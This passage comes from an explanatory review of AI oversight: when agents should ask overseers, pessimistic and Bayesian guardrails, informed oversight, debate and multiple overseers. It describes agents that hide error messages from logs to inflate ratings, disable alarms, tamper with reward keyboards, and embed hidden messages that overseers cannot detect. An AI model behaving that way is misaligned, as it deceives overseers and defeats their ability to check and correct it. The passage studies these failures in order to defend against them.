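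The agent must also observe its situation completely, and the overseer's policy must stay the same. Suppose the robot's owner has always let it leave hot coffee on a low table, and then her child learns to walk. If the robot's description of the kitchen doesn't include the child, her old answers will still look relevant. Even if it does, the theorem doesn't cover an owner who changes her mind about the table, because her policy has changed.

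Finally, zero regret means only that the agent does as well as its overseer. If the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, she has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and so does an agent that copies her perfectly. Plaut and colleagues argue that the overseer in high-stakes work should be someone who is almost always safe. They suggest that perhaps applications where nobody like that exists should be avoided.

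## How does an agent with several hypotheses about the world decide when to ask?

Plaut's agents judge a new situation by how close it is to situations the overseer has already dealt with. An agent can instead assign probabilities to a list of hypotheses about how the world works. After every observation, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The updated probabilities are the agent's *posterior*. The agent still needs a rule for dealing with hypotheses that are unlikely but alarming.

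### Three hypotheses about a shelf

Suppose the coffee robot wants to put a tray of cups on a shelf it has never used. It has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance that the cups fall |
|---|---|---|
| the shelf is firm | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| a screw is loose | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| the bracket has failed | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average chance of harm is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.023. If the owner has set a limit of 0.03, a robot that goes by the average uses the shelf without asking.

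A more cautious robot adds hypotheses, starting with the most likely, until they cover a fixed share of the probability, then uses the highest risk among them. Covering 95% takes the first two hypotheses, with a highest risk of 0.05, and covering 99% takes all three, with a highest risk of 0.9. Both risks are over the limit, so the robot asks. This works only if the coverage is high. A robot that covered 85% would consider only the firm shelf, with its risk of 0.001, and would be less cautious than the robot that averages.

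The cautious rules react to disagreement among the hypotheses, which a question can reduce. Nearly four fifths of the average risk comes from the possibility that the bracket has failed, and the owner probably knows whether it has. If the risk came from a shaky gripper instead, the hypotheses would agree about the risk, and the owner could only say whether she accepts it.

Suppose the robot hands her the tray and watches. It believes she would use the shelf nine times in ten if it is firm, half the time if a screw is loose, and never if the bracket has failed. If she uses the shelf, the posterior probabilities become 0.953 for a firm shelf, 0.047 for a loose screw and 0 for a failed bracket. The 95% robot now needs only the firm-shelf hypothesis, so it can use the shelf itself. The 99% robot has to see her use the shelf on four separate days. A robot that learned only from whether the cups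 stayed up would need to see 11 trays for 95% coverage and 44 for 99%. If she puts the tray on the table instead, the probability of a failed bracket rises from 2% to about 13%.

### Would the advisor ever do this?

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that learns from an advisor's choices in this way. It has a finite number of hypotheses about a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis covers both how the world responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each one. The agent starts with equal probabilities and then works as follows:

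1. Pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follow the policy that would be best if it were true. This method is called *posterior sampling*.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it in this state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, take the action. If not, delegate, which means letting the advisor act and watching what she does.
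3. Update the probabilities, and discard any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold η.
4. After a fixed number of steps, pick a hypothesis again.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of that interval it takes any action that passes the test, and delegates when none does.

The test in step 2 relies on Kosoy's assumption that the advisor is *ε-sane*, not on a probability of harm. An ε-sane advisor has a more than ε chance of taking a best long-term action, and she never takes an action that reduces what anyone could achieve in the long run, so anything she might do is safe. In the shelf example, the robot delegates because the advisor would never use a shelf with a failed bracket. Once she uses the shelf, the robot can rule out the failed-bracket hypothesis and use the shelf too.

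If a harmless alternative exists, an ε-sane advisor won't accept even a 0.1% chance of irreparable harm. An owner who puts heirloom china on a loose shelf isn't ε-sane, although one who risks replaceable mugs might be. The only risk the agent knowingly takes is discarding a true hypothesis.

The advisor can be mediocre in other respects. When every action is safe, even an advisor who chooses at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε, so an agent that always delegated could perform badly. Posterior sampling lets the agent outperform the advisor.

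Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by counting the information the agent gains from each one. When the agent delegates because a proposed action fails the test, it assigns a probability of at least η to the advisor taking that action with a chance above ε, and a probability of at least η to her never taking it. Watching her therefore gives the agent information at least proportional to ηε. With *N* equally likely hypotheses, the agent has at most ln *N* of information to gain, so it expects to delegate at most about (ln *N*)/(ηε) times.

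Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and ε is 0.1. If η is 0.001, this limit is about 23,000 delegations, ignoring a constant, and the agent has at most a 0.9% chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis. If η is 0.01, the limit falls to about 2,300, but the chance of discarding the true hypothesis can be as high as 9%.

With the best settings, the bound on lost reward grows as the planning horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a million steps, these come to about 32,000 and 32. Both figures leave out the effect of the number of hypotheses, so the 32 delegations can't be compared directly with the 32,000 questions that Plaut's agent may need in one dimension. In the worst case, ten hypotheses multiply both figures by more than 30, which makes the bound on lost reward as large as the total reward. For the bound to fall to 1%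 of the total, the horizon must be at least 10¹⁴ steps. The designer also has to know the horizon in advance to choose the settings.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered, and each hypothesis's predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. The paper calls the hypotheses world-models and the overseer a mentor. At each step, the agent takes the most likely world-models until their combined posterior probability exceeds a parameter β, so setting β to 0.95 or 0.99 selects the same hypotheses as the two cautious robots did. A policy's *pessimistic value* is its lowest expected reward across these world-models, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

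The agent treats harm only as lost reward and has no separate limit on it. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the pessimistic value is 0.4, and the mentor would earn 0.7. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.3/2, or 15%. A pessimistic value of 0 means that every available policy might earn nothing, and in that case the agent always defers.

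Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor, as in an example where the mentor flips a fair coin at each step and earns 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before, such as a flood in the kitchen. The proof uses an invented world-model, a twin of the true world that is identical until the first flood, after which every reward is zero forever. Until a flood happens, the agent's observations fit both worlds equally well, so they never make the twin less likely relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the twin among the world-models it considers. Any action that would cause a flood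 then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability the agent gave the true world at the start and *c* is how likely the twin is relative to the truth. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but a program within the agent's computing limits must be able to recognise it. The protection ends once the event has happened. If the mentor floods the kitchen, the theorem no longer covers floods in general, although it may still cover a flood that reaches the living room.

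The same caution might stop an agent from tampering with its own rewards. Suppose it can't tell whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the second hypothesis but a low one under the first, so a pessimistic agent that considers both leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and say that worrying arguments deserve more weight than reassuring ones.

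### Can an agent be too pessimistic to be useful?

An agent pessimistic enough to be safe may defer to its mentor for too long to be useful. For any fixed β below 1, the probability of deferring approaches zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter would have liked a finite-time bound, but know of none for environments this general. They also cite experiments by Gaskett from 2003, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

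They argue that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to act on any pattern that a reasonable observer would be 99% sure is real. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people very often fail to notice and exploit such patterns. If so, the agent would have many opportunities to outperform a human mentor.

This is plausible for a β of 0.99, but the safety theorem may require a much higher one. Suppose the true world started with a probability of 0.01 and the twin is a thousandth as likely. The agent then needs a β of 0.9999999 to be 99% sure of never causing the event. An agent that needs that much certainty before it exploits a pattern can exploit far fewer patterns. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true world gains probability before the agent takes over. If this raised the true world's probability to 0.5, the required β would be 0.999995,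 which is still extreme.

### Asking when models of the overseer disagree

An agent doesn't need a model of the world if it only has to act as its overseer would. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent has a set of models of the overseer. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the likelier ones. The agent then takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any kept model assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks with the remaining probability.

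The robot's beliefs about what its owner does with the tray show how this works:

| Model of the owner | Posterior | Uses the shelf | Uses the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| she knows the shelf is firm | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| she knows a screw is loose | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| she knows the bracket has failed | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

If α is 0.05, the robot keeps the first two models. It uses the shelf with probability 0.5, uses the table with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.4. If α is 0.01, it keeps all three models, never uses the shelf without asking, and asks with probability 0.9.

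As long as the agent keeps the true model, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the overseer would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent keeps the true model for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is that model's starting probability. If *w* is 0.5 and α is 0.01, this probability is at least 98%. They also show that events that are sufficiently unlikely when the overseer acts remain unlikely when the agent does, provided the world responds the same way to both. This agent has no reward to pursue, so it isn't designed to outperform its overseer.

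The agent may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The formal bound on how often it asks is very loose. With two actions and the figures above, this bound would allow the agent to ask on one step in ten for about 120 billion steps.

In a toy example, the agent asked far less than that. An imitator took over from a travel agent, choosing restaurants for three clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent, and it helped that the true model was among them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run on average, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

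### A bound on harm that can stop another agent

The agents described so far choose their own actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate guardrail that checks actions proposed by any agent. The guardrail has several hypotheses about the world, one of which is assumed to be right, but nobody knows which. If it followed the majority, it could overrule the right hypothesis. If it used the highest risk estimate from any hypothesis, it would never underestimate the risk, but one implausible hypothesis could block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among only the hypotheses that are plausible enough given the evidence.

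Bengio and colleagues prove two main versions of this. The first assumes the observations are independent samples from one fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm under it, and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. For the shelf, the products are 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.018, so it picks the failed bracket and reports a risk of 0.9. With enough data, the true risk is never higher than the reported risk, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is needed.

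The second version doesn't need independent samples, so it suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail uses the imitator's α rule to choose which hypotheses to keep, then takes the highest risk among them as its bound. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ this bound is never below the true risk at any step. Suppose the true hypothesis had a starting probability of 0.5. With α at 0.05, the robot's bound on the risk from the shelf is 0.05, and it can rely on such bounds with about 90% confidence. With α at 0.01, the confidence rises to about 98%, but the bound rises to 0.9.

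The guardrail rejects an action if the bound exceeds a limit, and a designer can decide what the agent does next. For the shelf, the bound exceeds the limit of 0.03 but the average risk doesn't, so the robot has a good reason to ask about the bracket. If the average also exceeded the limit and the hypotheses agreed, the robot could refuse or ask whether the owner accepts the risk. Bengio and colleagues don't include asking in their method, but they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might keep the guardrail from being too cautious.

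The guardrail was tested on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever's reward depended on visible features and one of 1,024 possible hidden patterns. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so seeking higher rewards increased the risk of an explosion. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the machine exploded or the guardrail rejected every lever.

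When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, and sometimes did worse on both reward and explosions. The experiment doesn't show that the cautious bound is better than the average, even though the true pattern was always among the hypotheses. With a risk limit of 0.1 per pull, even a guardrail that used the true risk allowed many explosions, because 25 pulls at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one.

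Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. One hypothesis might predict actual harm and another only recorded harm, and the two fit the evidence equally well until the record fails. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both hypotheses until then. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the hypothesis that predicts actual harm.

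### Acting only when every remaining hypothesis allows it

*SafeCommit*, the August 2026 proposal with the example of the temporary folder and the completion note, applies a similar rule to software agents with long-term memory. Its hypotheses are the possible worlds that the agent's evidence leaves open. The agent may take an action only if it is safe in all of those worlds. If no action qualifies, the agent runs the harmless check, such as reading who owns the folder, that should do the most to rule out the worlds where acting would be unsafe. If checks don't help enough, it postpones the action, passes the decision to someone else, or gives up.

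The agent scores how badly each possible world fits the evidence and discards those that score above a cutoff, rather than using a Bayesian posterior to decide which to keep. It sets the cutoff from past cases in which the true world is known. For a 5% target and 2,000 such cases, the cutoff is the 1,901st smallest of the true worlds' scores. If new cases resemble the old ones, the agent wrongly discards the true world at most 5% of the time, so it acts unsafely at most 5% of the time.

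The method did well in a simulation with three to six possible worlds and three possible actions per task:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Agent didn't act | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| don't act when worlds fit about equally well | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
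| act only if safe in every world, no checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| act only if safe in every world, with chosen checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

The strict rule made the agent safe, and a single well-chosen check raised its completion rate from 44.7% to 95.1%. Tightening the target from 5% to 1% reduced unsafe actions to 0.6% and increased completed tasks to 99.4%, with only slightly more checks. Caution had little downside because the checks were easy to make and always gave the right answer. A busy or unsure owner would be a worse source of answers.

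The simulation used no language model and relied on hand-written specifications of which actions were safe in which worlds. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so the risk still builds up over a long run. *SafeCommit* suggests dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, but does not work out the details.

### When the truth isn't on the list

All of these methods assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the shelf is firm, but a washing machine on the other side of the wall shakes it during the spin cycle. The owner knows this and uses the shelf only when the machine is off. None of the robot's hypotheses includes the machine, so each time she uses the shelf, the robot becomes more confident that the shelf is always safe. It stops asking, and its posterior shows no sign of a problem. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% doesn't help, because the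 right hypothesis isn't in the robot's set.

*SafeCommit* measured this effect in a simulation that sometimes left the true world off the agent's list. When it was missing in about 10% of cases, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. The agent never postponed or passed on the decision, because the same wrong action could look right in every remaining world.

In theory, a designer can avoid the problem by including every hypothesis that a computer program could express, which Cohen and Hutter consider broad enough to make the assumption harmless. However, this leaves very little initial probability for the true hypothesis. If each program's starting probability halves with each extra bit of length, a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down starts at about 10⁻³⁰, and the safe settings of α and β depend directly on that number. Cohen and colleagues have no general advice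 on estimating it. They also acknowledge that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly, and hope that a close approximation would be good enough.

Bengio and colleagues note that if none of the agent's hypotheses is true, the posterior can still concentrate on those that best predict the data. This is only partly reassuring, because a hypothesis can predict ordinary conditions very well and still be wrong about rare failures.

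### Too many hypotheses to check

The calculations become harder as the list of hypotheses gets broader. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its horizon. With 4 actions, 10 observations and 3 rewards, each step has 120 possible combinations. If each step counts for 90% as much as the previous one and an error of 0.1 is tolerable, the algorithm needs to plan about 22 steps ahead, which means considering more than 10⁴⁵ sequences. They present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

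Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for plausible but alarming hypotheses. This makes the guardrail faster, but the networks' errors carry over into the bound. An agent that learns from what the guardrail lets through might also find actions that the networks wrongly rate as safe.

*SafeCommit* reduces the work by merging worlds that agree on which actions are safe. With three actions, each either safe or unsafe, this leaves at most eight groups, however many worlds there are. Someone still has to supply the rules for which actions are safe in each world and make sure the groups include the dangerous worlds.

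Another practical substitute is to train several networks and ask when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which a learner handed control to the demonstrator when its networks disagreed enough, which made the learner more robust. In a 2021 system by Hoque and others, the learner starts asking when its estimated error is high and continues until the estimate has fallen well below that level. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often. All of these experiments used environments that restart after a failure. Networks trained on the same examples can also easily make the same mistake, since they will all predict that the shelf is safe if none of those examples shows it shaking.

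## What if the overseer does not know the answer?

A robot can hand its owner a tray and watch where she puts it to learn whether a shelf is safe, but this works only if she knows whether it is. If she hasn't noticed that a bracket has failed, she may use the shelf without hesitation, and the robot will conclude that it is safe. People often answer questions when they don't know the answer. How much harm this does depends on what they don't know and how often they are wrong.

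### Four kinds of ignorance

The overseer may not know *the facts*. Suppose the coffee robot's question about the vase goes to a neighbour who is feeding the cat. She doesn't know whether the vase came from an antiques dealer or a supermarket. The owner does, so the robot has asked the wrong person.

The overseer may know the facts but miss *the consequences of a complex plan*. An office manager reads an agent's thirty-step plan for moving files to a new server and finds nothing wrong with any single step. She doesn't notice that step 25 schedules the nightly backup to run from an old account that step 12 closes.

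The overseer may not know *what the agent has left out*. For example, an agent might report on a software installation with a log that contains no errors because the agent sent the error messages somewhere else. Someone reading that log can't see that anything is missing, whereas the neighbour at least knows that she is guessing about the vase.

Finally, the overseer may not know *her own considered preferences*. Suppose an assistant asks a user whether to delete ten years of messages from a former partner. She knows what the messages are and that deletion is permanent, but she says yes on a bad evening and would have said no a month later. Nobody can look up the right answer for her, because she hasn't worked it out yet.

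*Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats what people want as a hidden reward that their feedback reveals imperfectly. The agent has a range of possible rewards, which depends on the feedback so far, the person or institution, and the setting. When that range is wide, choosing the action with the highest average reward isn't enough, and the agent should be cautious or ask for a review. For example, an agent that plans to reroute network traffic but doubts that the operator would approve should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation. Asking works if the operator has a view that the agent doesn't know. It works less well for the messages, where archiving them for a few months would probably do more good than asking again that evening.

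### How often can she be wrong?

In the earlier gamble (a gain of 10 with probability 0.9, a loss of 50 with probability 0.1), acting alone is worth 4 and asking a reliable overseer is worth 9 before the cost of the question. Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.1 × *q* × 50 = 9 − 14*q*.

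Asking beats acting alone only while *q* is below 5/14, or about 0.36. If the overseer answers by flipping a coin, the value of asking falls to 2, so the agent would do better acting alone. If asking subtracts 3 from the value, the limit on *q* falls to about 0.14.

If the overseer refuses good actions at rate *r* and permits bad ones at rate *s*, asking is worth 9 − 9*r* − 5*s*. Wrongful refusals lower this value more than wrongful approvals at the same rate, because good actions are nine times as common. An overseer who approves everything has *r* = 0 and *s* = 1, which brings the value back to 4, so asking gains nothing.

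The limit on *q* also depends on the size of the possible loss:

| Possible loss (probability 0.1) | Best choice alone | Value of asking | Asking helps while *q* is below | Value if she approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | act, 8 | 9 − 10*q* | 0.10 | 8 |
| 50 | act, 4 | 9 − 14*q* | 0.36 | 4 |
| 90 | either, 0 | 9 − 18*q* | 0.50 | 0 |
| 200 | refuse, 0 | 9 − 29*q* | 0.31 | −11 |

In the last row, having an overseer who approves everything is worse than having no overseer. The agent would have safely refused on its own, but her automatic approval leads it to take a gamble worth −11.

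### Does a safe advisor have to understand the agent?

Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by assuming an advisor whose own actions are always safe. One objection is that an action's safety can depend on things that only the agent's model of the world contains. An advisor who doesn't understand that model can't reliably avoid disaster, so the assumption seems to require that the advisor understand the agent very well.

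Kosoy replies that what the advisor does next depends on what she has been thinking as well as on what she sees. Even if the agent has acted exactly as she would have, its reasoning is hidden, so she can't take over halfway through and continue the plan. Kosoy proposes that the advisor keep a diary, writing down her reasoning as fully as she can while she acts, and that the agent learn to do the same, so each can pick up where the other stopped. The theory would treat the diary as part of the environment and assume that writing in it has no other effect on the world.

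The objection is harder to answer if the agent has started to build a nuclear reactor, because an advisor who is sensible everywhere else may do something disastrous next to a half-built reactor that she doesn't understand. Kosoy answers that the advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an agent that does only what the advisor might do has to write the explanation first. Kosoy accepts that this amounts to making the agent transparent, but argues that the learning method produces this transparency without a separate technique.

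Kosoy offered the diary as an idea to formalise later. It seems to work for an advisor who knows that she doesn't understand reactors. An advisor who wrongly thinks she understands them won't wait for the explanation. The diary also helps little if the advisor can't tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one.

### Informed oversight

The researcher Paul Christiano calls the more general problem *informed oversight*. To reward an agent for good actions, an overseer needs to know everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Suppose she wants an agent to protect her computers and rewards it whenever she sees no sign of an attack. The agent can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms that would reveal them. Watching every bit that crosses the network wouldn't help her if she couldn't tell what the bits were doing.

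Even an overseer who is more intelligent than the agent may be unable to check its answers. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, LessWrong, 2016) gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku with several possible solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer can find solutions of her own, but most won't match the fragment, so she can't tell whether it belongs to a valid solution. In another example, the overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect such messages. She has to give every picture the same score, so the agent has no reason to leave the messages out. In both cases, producing the answer is much easier than checking it. Letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts would help, but jessicat notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

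The overseer could refuse any action she doesn't understand. Christiano objects that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that could never take them would be much less useful. There is also no clear line between actions whose consequences she understands and actions whose consequences she doesn't. If she accepts an action because similar ones have gone well before, she is trusting appearances again, and the network with the disabled alarms would pass that test.

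The overseer could also ask herself whether she would approve of the plan if she had thought of it. But a person who works out a sophisticated plan usually knows why it should succeed, whereas an agent may have found the same plan by searching through thousands for one she would like.

Searching for the plan an overseer will rate highest is particularly risky when she hasn't stated all her criteria. Suppose 1 plan in 100 has a flaw that her stated criteria don't cover, and the flaw makes her rate the plan above any sound one, perhaps because it saves money by skipping an inspection. An agent that proposes the first workable plan it finds will offer her a flawed one 1% of the time. An agent that examines 500 plans and proposes the one she would rate highest will offer the same overseer a flawed one 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

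This is a reason to use a list of criteria only for checking plans that the agent produced in some other way, such as by imitating how people plan. It also means a designer can't measure *q* on ordinary plans and assume it will stay the same when the agent searches harder.

### When the overseer and the agent each know something

In the original off-switch game, the robot has no information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each of them private information while keeping their goals identical. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained code that is equally likely to work only on the old version or only on the new one, and only the agent knows which. Refusing to run the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

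| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run it?", the overseer learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, a yes is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she approves. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The overseer can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest they can achieve without more communication. Like Tong's warehouse robot, the agent conveys information by asking only in some cases.

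If the agent could tell the overseer which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. The paper proves more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, and if the overseer can pass on everything she has observed, the agent never needs to defer. In either case, the one who receives the other's observations can make the decision, even if neither knows the whole truth.

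Smaller improvements in information can instead make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the user at first sees only the first digit, and the agent's best policy is to ask every time. Once she sees the full version number, the best policy is to run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. In another example, allowing the agent one more possible message makes it go from always asking to hardly ever asking.

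An agent that acts without asking in these games is doing what is best for the user, as long as the payoffs include everything she cares about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that they may not. For instance, she might mind not being consulted. The results also assume that asking does not lower the payoff, that there is only one decision, and that the user is rational. The paper does not establish how often such examples arise in practice. The results still suggest that the agent should include what it knows in the question, since "May I run this modern code?" is worth twice as much here as "May I run it?"

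### Rewarding what the overseer can see

An agent may also learn to leave out information if people train it by judging only what they can see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an agent's attempts, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the person sees only part of each attempt. In one example, an agent installing graphics software can add a command that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

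Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure −5, and skipping the installation 0. If the agent leaves error messages visible, the overseer gives it an average score of 2.5. If it hides them and she thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure rather than a skipped installation, she scores each silent log at −0.5, and the average rises to 4.75. Training therefore rewards hiding errors, even though the software fails just as often.

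Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. An agent with a suspicious overseer can make the opposite mistake, which they call *overjustification*. Because she might otherwise think it had done nothing, the agent produces long logs that she would rather not read. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with an adviser on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss next week's. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the overseer is not the best one, and the best one does not look best to her, then the first policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the second. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to her.

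A designer can try to correct for the overseer's beliefs about what she can't see. In four small tests with simulated people, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. Even with unlimited feedback, some ambiguity can remain. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so the designer can't tell from the overseer's choices how she values each case. The correction also requires knowing her beliefs, which vary from person to person.

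### Explanations

The office manager might have noticed the backup problem if the agent had explained how its steps depended on each other. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion of rewarding an agent with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the office manager would rate a plan 8 without an explanation and 3 once she understood its drawback. If a good explanation earns a bonus of 4, the agent gets 7 for explaining and 8 for not explaining. A bonus of 6 would make it explain, but a large bonus also favours plans that are easy to explain over better plans that are harder to explain.

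An agent that writes its own questions can phrase them to get a particular answer. A designer could let the agent decide only when to ask, and have a fixed procedure send the overseer a record of the plan and the agent's reasons. The overseer would then need the tools and time to read it. Explanations help most when she has all the information but can't see how it fits together. They help much less with omissions, because an agent with a reason to hide an error also has a reason to leave it out of the explanation.

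### Help from other AI systems

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to point out what the other left out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

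Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate didn't reliably help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is an error rate of 0.424. In the running example, debate would raise the value of asking from about 0.8 to 3.1, which is still less than the 4 from acting alone. This comparison is rough, because choosing between two statements differs from approving an action, and the questions were deliberately unfamiliar. But it shows that help can greatly improve an overseer's answers and still leave the agent better off acting alone.

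In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also did better than a single adviser, by 10% overall. Debate raised accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by 4.7% among sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong. However, two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage in giving people structured help over letting them consult a capable model freely.

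These results are compatible because the advisers had different jobs. It is easy to improve on an adviser who must defend a false answer half the time, but much harder to improve on one who is usually right and says what it thinks. Debate is therefore worth using mainly when the overseer has reason to doubt her adviser, as with an agent that may be hiding something. Even then, it has limits. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which debate didn't consistently beat judges working alone when the debaters had no extra information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

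### Several overseers

If three people each make mistakes 30% of the time, independently, their majority answer will be wrong 21.6% of the time. In the running example, this raises the value of asking from 4.8 to about 6, before accounting for the three people's time. If all three would miss the same problem for the same reason, asking all of them is no better than asking one.

The voting rule should depend on the size of the possible loss. If a single objection is enough to stop the action, the three overseers block 66% of good actions, and asking is worth only about 3 when the possible loss is 50. When the possible loss is 1,000, asking is worth about 0.4 under this rule but −14.5 under a majority vote, which permits too many disasters.

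In the debate experiments of Carro and colleagues, the best group method for human judges was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. At that accuracy, asking in the running example would be worth about 4.1, barely more than acting alone. Discussion was less dependable. When the AI judges on a panel were all of the same kind, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even when the correct judges had been more confident. On diverse panels, outnumbered judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

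More overseers can also mean more risk if the agent learns from what they do. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The amount by which its total reward falls behind the best mentor's grows more slowly than the length of the run. Its safety guarantee, like that of Cohen and Hutter's agent, covers any simply describable event only until a mentor causes it, so one careless mentor can end the protection against that event. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that at least one will is 9.6%.

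### Letting the overseer say "I don't know"

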